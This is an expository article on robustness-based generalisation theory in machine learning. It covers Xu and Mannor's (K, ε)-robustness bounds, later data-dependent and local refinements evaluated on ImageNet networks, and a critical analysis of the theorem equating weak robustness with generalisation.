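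probability of error ≤ γ + c‖w‖₂ + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where γ tends to zero for any fixed c as n grows. The formula averages the hinge loss over the examples, so c is now the distance that each example may move, and the total budget is n·c.

The proof divides the input region into small cells whose points are all within c of each other. For a fixed c, the number of cells is fixed, so the shares of training and test examples in each cell, counted separately for each label, become almost equal as n grows. Nearly every test example can then be paired with a training example that has the same label and lies in the same cell. The hinge loss of a paired test example exceeds that of its training example by at most c‖w‖₂, and each unpaired test example adds at most one error.

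The second step lets c fall to zero, so that the penalty no longer distorts the choice of classifier. The only general limit on the learned weights is ‖w‖ ≤ 1/c, so the hinge loss of an unpaired example can be of order 1/c. This means c must fall more slowly than γ, but a smaller c requires more cells, which slows the fall of γ. Xu and colleagues mention one suitable schedule, under which the number of cells is at most n^(1/8)/ln 2 − 1. With a million training examples, that allows seven cells, so this proof too guarantees little at realistic sample sizes.

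Under this schedule, a kernel support vector machine reaches the Bayes risk if the kernel also maps nearby inputs to nearby points and is *universal*, meaning that its classifiers can approximate any continuous function. The proof largely follows an earlier one by Ingo Steinwart, but it uses robustness, where Steinwart used stability and the richness of the class, to show that the training loss is close to the expected loss. The other steps, which show that the best achievable loss is low, do not depend on robustness.

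For Lasso, Xu and colleagues use the kernel density estimate ν̂ₙ from Xu's general consistency argument. If every entry in a column changes by cₙ, the column changes by a vector of length √n·cₙ. A budget of √n·cₙ per column therefore lets the adversary move every training example anywhere within a box of half-width cₙ. The estimate is then one of the distributions that the penalty guards against, and

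√E_ν̂ₙ[(y − x·v)²] ≤ ‖y − Xv‖₂/√n + cₙ‖v‖₁ + cₙ.

On the left, x and y are the features and price of one house drawn from ν̂ₙ. The last cₙ on the right appears because the boxes also allow the prices to change. If ν̂ₙ converges to the true distribution and cₙ to zero, the expected squared error of Lasso approaches the lowest that any linear predictor can achieve.

The theorem assumes that the data are bounded and have a density, that cₙ → 0, and that n·cₙ^(p+1) → ∞. The exponent is p + 1 because each box has one dimension for every feature and one for the price. The first version also assumes a fixed limit on the size of the weights. A second version removes this limit but requires cₙ to fall more slowly. Without the limit, squared errors can be of order 1/cₙ², so the error of the density estimate must vanish faster than cₙ².

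Only the change to each entry has to shrink, but the budget for the whole column grows. With three features, for instance, cₙ = n^(−1/5) meets the conditions of the first version. As n rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, cₙ falls from about 0.16 to 0.06 and the column budget √n·cₙ rises from about 16 to 63.

A cₙ that does not shrink can prevent consistency. Suppose y = x + e, where the only feature x and the noise e are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best weight is 1, with an expected squared error of 1. If cₙ stays at 0.6, Lasso in the limit minimises √((1 − v)² + 1) + 0.6|v| over the weight v. The minimum is at v = 0.25, where the expected squared error is about 1.56.

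But a cₙ that shrinks faster than the theorem allows does not necessarily prevent consistency. With a fixed number of features and bounded data, ordinary least squares, which has cₙ = 0, is consistent among linear predictors. The lower limit on cₙ comes from the method of proof, which needs boxes large enough for the density estimate to converge.

### What the two cases support

The abstract of the paper on support vector machines describes the new proof as "establishing robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". The proofs support robustness as an explanation because they derive consistency from the effect of small changes in the data, without measuring the richness of the hypothesis class. This improves on explanations based on stability for Lasso, which is not stable when one training example changes. But robustness is not the only possible explanation, since other proofs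 had already established both consistency results.

As with empirical risk minimisation, the fact that a method can be written as robust optimisation doesn't show that it works well. In their paper on Lasso, Xu and colleagues show that a penalty based on any norm of v corresponds to some uncertainty set, and later researchers derived similar penalties from a worst case over distributions near the empirical one. The correspondence holds however large the penalty is. Lasso still solves a robust optimisation problem when c is so large that every weight is zero and its predictions don't depend on the features.

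A protected algorithm can also fail because it is protected against the wrong changes. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. In its feature space, any two different emails are √2 apart, even if they differ by one comma. The penalty protects the classifier against small movements in that space, but a new email is never that close to a training email. The classifier therefore gives every new email the same answer and errs on half of them if spam makes up half of all mail, even though its training error can be as low as the user likes. The failure fits Xu's claim that robustness is necessary, since this classifier is fragile to small changes in the emails themselves. But proving this claim would require showing that every fragile algorithm fails, which neither this example nor the success of two robust algorithms can do.

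The pairing proof uses only one fact about the trained classifier, which is that its loss on a test example is not much higher than its loss on a nearby training example with the same label. Xu and Mannor built a more general definition of robustness on this property.

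## Generalisation bounds from similar loss on similar points

Xu and Mannor start from a partition of the data space Z, the set of all possible examples, into K disjoint cells C₁, …, C_K. A learning algorithm A is *(K, ε)-robust* if, for every training sample s, every training example sᵢ and every point z in the same cell as sᵢ,

|l(A(s), sᵢ) − l(A(s), z)| ≤ ε(s).

The tolerance ε may depend on the training sample, but the cells must be chosen independently of it. The condition does not restrict the loss in cells without training examples.

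Every algorithm meets this definition for some K and ε. If losses lie between 0 and M, a single cell containing every point gives K = 1 and ε = M. Robustness in this sense is therefore a matter of degree, and it is informative only when K and ε are both small.

Suppose a spam filter describes each email by two measurements between 0 and 1, and its boundary always lies at least 0.15 away from every training email. Dividing the square of possible measurements into 100 small squares with sides of 0.1, and then splitting each one by label, gives 200 cells. The diagonal of a small square is about 0.14, so the boundary cannot cross a square that contains a training email. The filter therefore gives every email in a training email's cell the same answer. These emails also share a label, so they have the same 0–1 loss, and the filter is (200, 0)-robust. This holds even if the training error is high,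 because a filter that mislabels a training email also mislabels every other email in its cell.

An algorithm without a margin can still be robust if its loss changes by at most c per unit of distance, because cells of diameter γ then give ε = cγ. Support vector machines and Lasso meet this condition because they penalise large weights, which limits c. For a neural network, c can double with every layer, regardless of how many units each layer has. With ten layers, c could then be about 1,000, and keeping ε at 0.1 would require cells only 0.0001 across.

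### The bound and its proof

Theorem 3 of Xu and Mannor applies to any (K, ε)-robust algorithm whose losses lie between 0 and M. If the n training examples are independent draws from μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(A(s)) − Rₙ(A(s))| ≤ ε(s) + M·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof begins by counting. Let Nᵢ be the number of training examples in cell Cᵢ, and let D = Σ |Nᵢ/n − μ(Cᵢ)| be the total difference between the cells' shares of the sample and their probabilities. Shares and probabilities both add up to 1, so the cells with too many training examples account for exactly half of D. If D is at least λ, the union of those cells therefore has a share at least λ/2 above its probability. For any one union of cells, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such an excess to exp(−2n(λ/2)²) = exp(−nλ²/2). There are 2^K possible unions, so

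P(D ≥ λ) ≤ 2^K · exp(−nλ²/2).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem.

Let aᵢ be the expected loss of the trained predictor on a new example from Cᵢ. The predictor's risk is then Σ μ(Cᵢ)aᵢ. Replacing each probability μ(Cᵢ) with the share Nᵢ/n changes this sum by at most M·D. The result, Σ (Nᵢ/n)aᵢ, is the empirical risk with each training example's loss replaced by the expected loss in its cell. By robustness, each of these replacements changes the loss by at most ε(s). The gap between risk and empirical risk is therefore at most ε(s) + M·D.

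The counting step does not involve the predictor, so the richness of the class H does not appear in the bound, and the algorithm may choose its predictor after receiving the data.

But the cells have to be fixed before training. Consider a filter that memorises its training emails and is wrong about all others. If someone drew the cells after training, one cell could contain exactly the training emails and another everything else. K would then be 2, and ε would be 0 because the loss is zero throughout the first cell and the second is exempt. The formula would give a tiny gap even though the filter's risk is close to 1.

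### The number of cells

With M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.12 when K = 100 and about 11.8 when K = 1,000,000. The gap between two losses of at most 1 can't exceed 1, so the second bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it excludes nothing. At this sample size, the term passes 1 when K reaches about 7,200. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes roughly 139 training examples per cell.

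The number of cells, K, grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If each of d measurements lies between 0 and 1, boxes with sides of 0.1 divide the input space into 10^d cells. That is 100 cells for two measurements and a million for six. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 measurements, so it needs 10^784 cells. Even with sides of 0.5, there would be about 10^236.

Larger cells reduce K but usually raise ε. Suppose the loss changes by no more than the largest change in any of the d measurements. Boxes with sides γ then give ε = γ and K = γ^(−d), and the two terms of the bound are similar in size when γ is on the order of n^(−1/(d+2)). With ten measurements, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data.

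A user often learns the margin, and with it the best K, only after training. Xu and Mannor allow for this by fixing one partition for every K in advance and giving each partition's bound a failure probability of δ/(K(K+1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and the user may pick the lowest. For the filter with 200 cells and 10,000 training emails, this raises the bound only from 0.168 to 0.174.

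### Pseudo-robustness

A single training email close to the boundary can break the definition. An algorithm is *(K, ε, n̂)-pseudo-robust* if the condition on losses holds for at least n̂ of the n training examples. The bound then becomes

(n̂/n)·ε(s) + M·((n − n̂)/n + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)).

The proof is the same, except that each exempt example may contribute a difference of up to M. If 9,500 of the 10,000 training emails keep the required distance from the boundary, the bound for the spam filter rises by 0.05, to about 0.22.

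The same relaxation helps with unbounded data, which no finite number of small cells can cover. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses it for networks that take a whole sample as input and estimate the parameters of the distribution it was drawn from. The cells cover a bounded region, and the few training inputs outside that region are exempt from the similar-loss condition.

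### Counting only the occupied cells

Real data tend to leave most cells empty. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, used this to address a problem that Xu and Mannor had left open. Let T be the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and let ζ be the highest loss of the trained predictor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most

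ε(s) + ζ·((√2 + 1)·√(T·L/n) + 2T·L/n), where L = ln(2K/δ).

K now appears only inside a logarithm. With 10,000 examples that fall in ten of a million cells, the terms after ε(s) come to about 0.35 instead of 11.8.

Other researchers had already proved that a term of order √K is unavoidable for some distributions, so an improvement had to depend on the data. The empty cells are difficult to handle because there may be very many of them, each with a small probability. Kawaguchi and colleagues bound the total probability of the empty cells indirectly. The occupied cells contain the whole sample, so if their true probability can't be much lower than their share of the sample, little probability is left for the empty cells. When the cells' probabilities fall exponentially from the most likely cell to the least likely, T grows only like a power of ln n, whatever the value of K.

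In their measurements on seven image collections, including MNIST's handwritten digits, T was far below K, but this alone does not make the bound useful. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and boxes with sides of 0.1, K is 10^784, so L is about 1,800. With losses of up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is below 1 only if all the images fall into at most three cells.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also used a random projection to reduce each image to three numbers, which left K = 100 cells, fewer than 30 of them occupied. They conclude that their bound is much tighter here too, but the formula above does not support this for the 0–1 loss. With 30 occupied cells, the new formula adds 0.16 to ε(s), while the original adds 0.05. The new formula gives the lower value only if at most two cells are occupied. The measurements also leave out ε, which could be large when very different images share a cell. The new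 bound is therefore tighter when K is large and few cells are occupied, but these experiments do not establish a useful guarantee for image classifiers.

### Overlapping classes

A large ε can make the bound vacuous however few cells there are. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) argues that this happens even for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible risk. Suppose 2 per cent of all mail comes from a region where spam and wanted messages can be identical. The best classifier must give identical texts the same answer, so its loss is 0 on some emails in the region and 1 on others right next to them. If a cell contains both correctly and wrongly classified emails, including at least one training email, then ε = 1. The bound is then above 1 at every sample size, although the classifier errs on at most 2 per cent of emails. Smaller cells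 do not help, because the labels are mixed at every scale.

The theorem is stated for every finite partition of the region, which is too strong, because cells may also separate examples by label, as they do for the large-margin filter. For the newsletter that 70 per cent of recipients want, the best classifier labels every copy "wanted", so its loss is 0 on wanted copies and 1 on copies marked as spam. With one cell for each label, ε is 0. Xu and Mannor give a similar example, a learner that labels each of K input cells by a majority vote of the training examples in it, which is (2K, 0)-robust however noisy the labels are.

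Any classifier chosen before the data arrive, including the Bayes-optimal one, is (2, 0)-robust under the 0–1 loss, with one cell for the examples it gets right and another for those it gets wrong. The objection does hold when the cells are defined by inputs alone, as is common in practice.

### Local bounds

Than and colleagues replace the single worst case ε(s) with an average over cells. Let εᵢ be the largest difference in loss between a training example in Cᵢ and any other point there. With high probability,

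R(A(s)) ≤ Rₙ(A(s)) + Σ (Nᵢ/n)·εᵢ + g,

where the sum runs over occupied cells and g is the counting term of Kawaguchi and colleagues. In the example with 2 per cent overlap, a partition into the overlap region and the rest brings the sum close to 0.02 in large samples, where ε(s) would be 1.

For the 0–1 loss, however, this way of measuring robustness gives the same penalty as pseudo-robustness with ε = 0. Each εᵢ is either 0 or 1, so the sum is the share of training examples in cells with mixed losses, (n − n̂)/n.

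Two other bounds also use averages within cells. One replaces εᵢ with the average difference in loss between a training example and a random new example from the same cell. The other drops the training loss and bounds the risk by Σ (Nᵢ/n)aᵢ + g, where aᵢ is the expected loss in cell i.

Than and colleagues computed all of these for 20 networks trained on the 1,281,167 photographs of ImageNet. They formed 10,000 cells around randomly chosen held-out images and used 50,000 held-out images to estimate the losses in each cell. One network from each of the four architectures shows the pattern (0–1 loss, δ = 0.01):

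| Network | Test error | Single worst case ε | Worst case per cell | Average difference per cell | Average loss per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| VGG19 | 0.276 | 1.470 | 1.469 | 0.821 | 0.591 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.229 | 1.400 | 1.398 | 0.681 | 0.518 |
| SwinTransformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

Taking the worst case in each cell separately changes almost nothing. Even for the most accurate network, SwinTransformer B V2, the estimates imply that about 99.7 per cent of the training images lie in cells where the network classifies some images correctly and others incorrectly. With these cells, the network is neither robust nor pseudo-robust to any useful degree, yet it classifies 84 per cent of new images correctly.

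The two bounds based on averages stay below 1 for all 20 networks, but they depend on the held-out images. Than and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may differ from the true values. Hoeffding's inequality also bounds the risk without using cells, given 50,000 labelled images that played no part in choosing the network. The risk is then at most 0.007 above the error on those images, with the same 99 per cent confidence.

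Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a bound that needs only the training set. They replaced the robustness term with one for how the data are spread over the cells. This term includes Σ pᵢ², the probability that two random examples fall into the same cell. That probability does not shrink as the sample size n grows unless the number of cells K grows too. With K on the order of √n, the bound falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

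Their calculation uses cells formed by clustering the training images. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) points out that this seems to violate the theorem, which requires a partition chosen independently of the sample. Cells around random centres satisfy this requirement but gave vacuous bounds. Clustering a separate set of unlabelled images also satisfies it and gave almost the same results as clustering the training images, so a meaningful bound of this kind appears to need additional data.

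### Successful learners that are not robust

Simple learners can generalise without being robust. Suppose each email has a single measurement x, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and is spam exactly when x is above 0.5. A learner places its threshold halfway between the highest x among the wanted training emails and the lowest x among the training spam. Its training error is zero, and its risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

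The threshold almost never lands exactly on 0.5, so the learner mislabels the emails in the tiny gap between them. In any fixed finite partition, each side of 0.5 has at least one cell with positive probability within every distance of 0.5. In a large sample, the cell on the same side as the gap contains both correctly labelled training emails and mislabelled emails from the gap, so ε(s) = 1. No fixed partition avoids this, because the threshold changes with the sample. Pseudo-robustness covers this case, since with narrow intervals as cells, only the few training emails next to the boundary need an exemption.

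Other learners generalise without even being pseudo-robust. For example, a learner could label every email correctly except those whose measurement differs from that of a training email by less than 1/n² without being equal to it. These exceptions have a total probability of at most 2/n, so the risk tends to zero. Yet with probability 1, every training email shares its cell with some of the mislabelled emails, whatever the partition, so no training email meets the condition for any ε below 1.

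That learner is artificial, but trained networks have a similar weakness, since very small changes to an input can make them err. Zahavy, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms*, therefore relaxed the definition further. Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial weights, so they average the worst difference in a cell over repeated training runs. If this average is at most ε̄ for every training example, the gap between risk and empirical risk is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

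√((n·M·ε̄ + 2M²)/(δn)).

With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is vacuous unless ε̄ is below 0.05. In experiments with small networks on MNIST, training methods with lower measured ε̄ also had lower test error. This correlation is consistent with robustness helping, but it does not show that a fragile network must fail.

The (K, ε) property is thus sufficient for generalisation when K is small relative to n and ε is small, but not every learner that generalises has it. Xu and Mannor suggested studying nearest-neighbour methods with cells that change with the training sample, but left open whether such cells give a useful bound. The weaker reading of "necessary", that some robust learner succeeds wherever success is possible, holds for classification with a bounded list of measurements, because majority voting is robust at every sample size and its risk converges to the Bayes risk on every distribution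 if the cells shrink slowly enough. For the stronger reading, that every learner that generalises is robust, Xu and Mannor had to drop cells and compare only average losses over whole samples, which they call weak robustness.

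## The theorem that weak robustness is equivalent to generalisation

Generalisation concerns only average losses, so weak robustness compares the average loss on the training sample with the average loss on a test sample of the same size.

### The two definitions

Suppose training examples arrive in an infinite sequence s = (s₁, s₂, …), and let s(n) be the first n of them. Let hₙ be the predictor that an algorithm A learns from s(n). A test sample t(n) consists of n independent draws from the distribution μ, and L(h, t(n)) is the average loss of h on it. The empirical risk of hₙ is L(hₙ, s(n)). Xu and Mannor assume that losses lie between 0 and M. They define weak robustness and generalisation for one fixed training sequence, so only the test sample is random.

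*Generalisation.* As before, A generalises with respect to s if

lim sup [R(hₙ) − L(hₙ, s(n))] ≤ 0.

*Weak robustness.* A is weakly robust with respect to s if there are sets D₁, D₂, …, where Dₙ contains samples of size n, such that P(t(n) ∈ Dₙ) → 1 and

lim sup [sup L(hₙ, ŝ) − L(hₙ, s(n))] ≤ 0, with the inner supremum over ŝ in Dₙ.

Weak robustness means that the average loss on a test sample exceeds the training loss by at most a vanishing amount, except on a set of test samples whose probability also vanishes. Suppose a spam filter's training error settles at 3 per cent. The learner is weakly robust if, for every level above 3 per cent, such as 4 per cent, the probability that the test error exceeds that level tends to zero.

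Xu and Mannor prove (Theorem 18) that a learning algorithm A generalises with respect to a training sequence s if and only if it is weakly robust with respect to s. It follows that A generalises for almost every training sequence if and only if it is weakly robust for almost every one. Weak robustness is therefore necessary in the stronger sense that no learner generalises without it. An accurate learner still fails both conditions if its training error is misleadingly low.

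The usual definition of generalisation requires the gap to vanish only on average over training samples, which is slightly weaker than requiring it to vanish for almost every sequence. In the journal version, Xu and Mannor add absolute values to both definitions and leave the proof otherwise unchanged.

### Proof that weak robustness is sufficient

Take n large enough that t(n) falls outside Dₙ with probability at most δ, and that the average loss on every sample in Dₙ is at most ε above the training loss. Since hₙ does not depend on the test sample, its risk equals its expected average loss on t(n). Splitting this expectation according to whether t(n) is in Dₙ gives

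R(hₙ) = P(t(n) ∉ Dₙ)·E[L(hₙ, t(n)) | t(n) ∉ Dₙ] + P(t(n) ∈ Dₙ)·E[L(hₙ, t(n)) | t(n) ∈ Dₙ]

≤ δM + L(hₙ, s(n)) + ε.

With M = 1, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the risk exceeds the training loss by at most 0.03. Both δ and ε can be made arbitrarily small by taking n large enough, so the learner generalises.

### Proof that weak robustness is necessary

Xu and Mannor show that a learner that is not weakly robust does not generalise. The first step is Lemma 19. If A is not weakly robust with respect to s, there are numbers ε* > 0 and δ* > 0 such that, for infinitely many n,

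P(L(hₙ, t(n)) ≥ L(hₙ, s(n)) + ε*) ≥ δ*.

Suppose there were no such numbers. Then for every v = 1, 2, … there would be a sample size N(v) such that, for all n ≥ N(v), the test loss exceeds the training loss by 1/v or more with probability less than 1/v. We can choose these sizes so that they never decrease as v grows. For each n, let v(n) be the largest v ≤ n with N(v) ≤ n, and let Dₙ contain every sample whose average loss is less than L(hₙ, s(n)) + 1/v(n). A test sample then falls in Dₙ with probability greater than 1 − 1/v(n), and the average loss on Dₙ is never more than 1/v(n) above the training loss. Since v(n) tends to infinity, these sets meet the definition of weak robustness, which contradicts the assumption.

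The second step uses the law of large numbers in the form of Hoeffding's inequality. The predictor hₙ changes with n, but the inequality gives the same bound for every predictor chosen without using the test sample. The probability that L(hₙ, t(n)) differs from R(hₙ) by more than ε*/2 therefore tends to zero, and is below δ* for large n.

For infinitely many n, then, some test sample has both properties. Its average loss is at least L(hₙ, s(n)) + ε* and at most R(hₙ) + ε*/2. Hence

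R(hₙ) ≥ L(hₙ, s(n)) + ε*/2.

Neither side of this inequality involves the test sample, so the gap between risk and empirical risk is at least ε*/2 for infinitely many n, which means the learner does not generalise.

### The general version in the thesis

Theorem 8.1 of the thesis covers more cases. Xu lets L(h, t(n)) be any non-negative function of the predictor and the whole test sample, and he does not assume that the examples are independent. He replaces these assumptions with two conditions:

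- The loss is *uniformly enveloped*. For each n there is a function fₙ with L(h, t(n)) ≤ fₙ(t(n)) for every predictor h that the algorithm can produce, and E[fₙ·1(fₙ > M)], the part of the expectation of fₙ that comes from values above M, becomes negligible for large n as M grows.
- The loss *concentrates*. For any sequence of predictors hₙ that the algorithm can produce, L(hₙ, t(n)) − E[L(hₙ, t(n))] tends to zero in probability.

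The proof has the same structure. To prove sufficiency, Xu cuts the loss off at a high value M and uses the first condition to show that the remainder contributes little. To prove necessity, Xu uses the second condition in place of Hoeffding's inequality.

The first condition allows losses without an upper limit. Suppose a regression method always estimates house prices between zero and €1 million, while actual prices can be arbitrarily high. Its absolute error on a house with price y is at most y + €1 million. Xu proves that both conditions hold for the average loss on independent test data if such a bound has a finite expectation, which here means that prices have a finite mean.

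The theorem also covers *quantile loss*, the smallest value such that at least a share κ of the losses in a sample are at or below it. With κ = 0.9 and the 0–1 loss, the quantile loss is 0 if a filter errs on at most 10 per cent of the sample, and 1 otherwise. If a filter's true error rate were exactly 10 per cent, its quantile loss would keep jumping between 0 and 1 however large the test samples were. Xu therefore adds a condition that, in this case, keeps the true error rate of every possible filter at least a fixed distance from 10 per cent.

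For dependent data, the equivalence depends on the average test loss concentrating around its expected value. Xu proves the equivalence for data from a Markov chain, but it can fail when the dependence is too strong. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether all test emails are spam or all are wanted. The filter "nothing is spam" then has an average loss of 1 or 0, with equal probability, and an expected loss of 1/2. If its training error is also 1/2, it generalises. But it is not weakly robust, because test samples with an average loss of 1 have probability 1/2, so sets whose probability tends to 1 must eventually include some of them.

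Xu believed that weak robustness was the first necessary and sufficient condition for generalisation to apply beyond empirical risk minimisation. A finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension was already such a condition for empirical risk minimisation in classification. In the journal version, Xu and Mannor more cautiously present weak robustness as "the very first attempt" to characterise which learners generalise.

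### Metric learning

*Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning* (Bellet and Habrard, 2012) proves the equivalence for algorithms that learn a measure of distance or similarity. Such an algorithm might learn to place two spam emails close together and a spam email far from a wanted one. Its loss is computed on pairs of examples, and n examples give n² ordered pairs, including each example paired with itself. These pairs are not independent even if the examples are, because each example belongs to many pairs.

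Bellet and Habrard define generalisation and weak robustness as in the journal version, but with averages over pairs. They replace Hoeffding's inequality with McDiarmid's, which applies to any function of independent examples that changes little when one example is replaced. Replacing one example affects 2n − 1 of the n² pairs. If losses lie between 0 and B, this changes the average by less than 2B/n. The probability that the average differs from its expectation by at least ε is therefore at most 2·exp(−nε²/(2B²)). The rest of the proof follows Xu and Mannor.

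Apart from the absolute values, this is in effect a case of Xu's general theorem, since the loss is bounded and McDiarmid's inequality gives concentration. Bellet and Habrard take their theorem as confirmation that robustness is a fundamental property. The theorem extends the equivalence to another kind of learning, but its proof uses the same construction of Dₙ, so it can't be more informative about robustness than the original.

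### Two examples

In the earlier example, each email has one measurement x, uniform between 0 and 1, and is spam exactly when x is above 0.5. A lookup table that stores the training emails with their labels and labels all others "wanted" has zero training error but misses all new spam. Its risk is 1/2, so it doesn't generalise.

The table is not weakly robust either. Its error on a test sample is the share of spam in that sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this share is below 40 per cent is at most exp(−0.02n), which is about two in a billion for 1,000 emails. When n is large, sets Dₙ whose probability tends to 1 must therefore include samples with at least 40 per cent spam. On those samples, the loss exceeds the training loss by at least 0.4.

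The second learner ignores its data. After n training emails, it labels x as spam whenever the n-th binary digit of x is 1. The true label depends only on the first digit, so from n = 2 onwards the n-th digit is independent of it and the risk is 1/2. For almost every training sequence, the training error converges to 1/2, so the learner generalises. It is also weakly robust, because the error on a test sample converges to 1/2 too.

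Yet a tiny change to an email reverses the answer, because adding or subtracting 2^(−n) always flips the n-th digit of x. At n = 20, this change is less than one millionth. Suppose someone moves every correctly labelled training email by 2^(−n), in whichever direction keeps its true label. The resulting sample is almost identical to the training sample, but the error on it is 100 per cent. Weak robustness permits this because such samples have a vanishing probability, so Dₙ may exclude them all.

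The example also works with a low error rate. Another learner could label x correctly unless the binary digits of x from n + 1 to n + 10 are all zero. This learner's risk is 1/1,024 and its training error converges to the same value, so it also generalises and is weakly robust. But setting those ten digits to zero changes x by less than 2^(−n), so every email is within 2^(−n) of one that the learner gets wrong.

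### How close the condition is to a restatement

These examples suggest that weak robustness may be little more than another name for generalisation. The following objection is based on an analysis of the proof, not on published criticism.

There is a shorter proof of the necessary half. Let Dₙ contain every sample on which the average loss of hₙ is at most R(hₙ) + n^(−1/4). For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a test sample outside Dₙ at no more than exp(−2√n), which is about 10^(−87) for n = 10,000. On Dₙ, the average loss exceeds the training loss by at most

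R(hₙ) − L(hₙ, s(n)) + n^(−1/4).

If the learner generalises, the upper limit of this expression is at most zero, so the learner is weakly robust.

Like the sets in Lemma 19, this Dₙ selects samples by their loss under the trained predictor, regardless of whether they resemble the training sample. The two properties differ only in that generalisation uses the risk and weak robustness uses the average loss on a large test sample. The law of large numbers makes these nearly equal for any predictor.

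In the journal version, Xu and Mannor suggest regarding each sample in Dₙ as a "perturbed copy" of the training sample. This is only an interpretation, because the definition contains no distance, partition or limit on the size of a change. For the binary-digit learner, Dₙ includes nearly all possible samples but can exclude copies of the training sample that differ from it by less than a millionth.

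The theorem also depends on choosing Dₙ after training. Xu and Mannor fix the training sequence first, so Dₙ may depend on it, and in the thesis Xu makes this explicit by writing Dₙ(Sₙ), where Sₙ is the training sample. If Dₙ had to be fixed before training, weak robustness would not be necessary for generalisation. The learner that errs only on emails within 1/n² of a training email but not equal to it would still generalise, but it would not be weakly robust. If the probability of Dₙ tends to 1, then for almost every training sequence, s(n) is in Dₙ for infinitely many n. Almost every sample in Dₙ is close to another sample in Dₙ in which every measurement is slightly different, and the learner trained on the first gets every email in the second wrong.

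Neither half of the proof uses the fact that the training examples come from μ. If all the training emails were copies of one message, the theorem would still hold for that sequence. The bounds for (K, ε)-robust algorithms, by contrast, need a training sample from μ, because they rely on the share of training examples in each cell approaching that cell's true probability.

Any necessary and sufficient condition is logically equivalent to the property it characterises, so equivalence alone is not a defect. But the condition should describe the property in different terms. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension does this, because one can calculate it from the set of candidate predictors without knowing the distribution or running the algorithm. Checking weak robustness directly requires knowing how the trained predictor's average loss on new samples compares with its training loss, which is the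 same as knowing whether it generalises.

A necessary condition can also involve distance. Xu and Mannor cite a 2009 result by Zakai and Ritov that a supervised learner is uniformly consistent exactly when it estimates the true mean correctly in the limit and is *localizable*. A learner is localizable if, roughly, its prediction at a point changes little when it trains only on examples near that point. Localizability is closer to the ordinary idea of robustness, but the result concerns consistency and changes to the training set.

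### The case for the condition

Xu and Mannor defend weak robustness as an extension of the partition property. If for every ε > 0 there is a K such that an algorithm is (K, ε)-robust, the algorithm is also weakly robust. Here Dₙ can be the set of samples that have nearly the same share of examples in each cell as the training sample. The samples in Dₙ are in this case perturbed copies of the training sample. As in the consistency proof for support vector machines, almost every test example can be paired with a training example in the same cell, and the losses of each pair differ by at most ε.

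The thesis includes a bound on how many examples can be paired. Suppose the data space divides into K cells whose points are all within a distance γ of each other. With probability at least 1 − δ over both samples, the share of test examples that have their own training example within γ is at least

1 − √((8/n)·((K + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))).

For 200 cells and δ = 0.05, this is about 66 per cent with 10,000 emails and about 97 per cent with a million. If paired emails always have the same loss, as they do for the large-margin filter, the test error is at most 0.34 above the training error with 10,000 emails and at most 0.034 above it with a million.

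Weak robustness also covers learners that fail the partition definition. One is the learner that places its threshold halfway between the wanted training emails and the spam. Xu has a general proof for such cases, which works as follows for thresholds. Divide the range of x into 40 equal intervals. All thresholds in the same interval give the same answers outside it, so their losses differ on at most 2.5 per cent of emails. Let Dₙ contain the samples that meet two requirements for every interval:

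1. At most 5 per cent of the emails lie in the interval.
2. The errors that thresholds in the interval make outside it, as a share of all emails in the sample, are at most 0.05 higher than in the training sample.

Whichever threshold the learner picks, its error on a sample in Dₙ is then at most 0.1 above its training error. There are only 80 requirements, so by the law of large numbers, for almost every training sequence, the probability that a test sample meets all of them tends to 1. Finer intervals reduce the 0.1 to any desired level.

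Xu's proof applies whenever the class has a *finite bracketing number*. This means that, for every ε > 0, there are finitely many pairs of lower and upper functions such that the expected difference within each pair is at most ε and every possible predictor's loss function lies between the two functions of some pair. Statisticians already knew that learners with this property generalise, and Xu's contribution was to attribute their generalisation to robustness.

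In these proofs, Dₙ depends on the training sample but not on the loss of the predictor that the algorithm picks. Showing that the predictor does well on all of Dₙ therefore takes an argument about cells or brackets, which makes the result informative. But the necessary half of the theorem does not extend to these choices of Dₙ. A learner can generalise without cells of similar loss, as the threshold learner does, and a nearest-neighbour rule can generalise even when its class of possible predictors is too rich for finitely many brackets. Weak robustness is necessary for every learner only when Dₙ is unrestricted, because Dₙ can then be chosen for the predictor's low loss on it.

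### Confusion with pseudo-robustness

Pseudo-robustness, the partition condition with some training examples exempt, is not necessary for generalisation, since the learner that errs only very close to its training emails generalises without it. But readers can easily mistake the theorem for a statement about this more concrete property. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) treats "weak robustness" as another name for pseudo-robustness and states that an algorithm generalises well "if and only if it is pseudo-robust".

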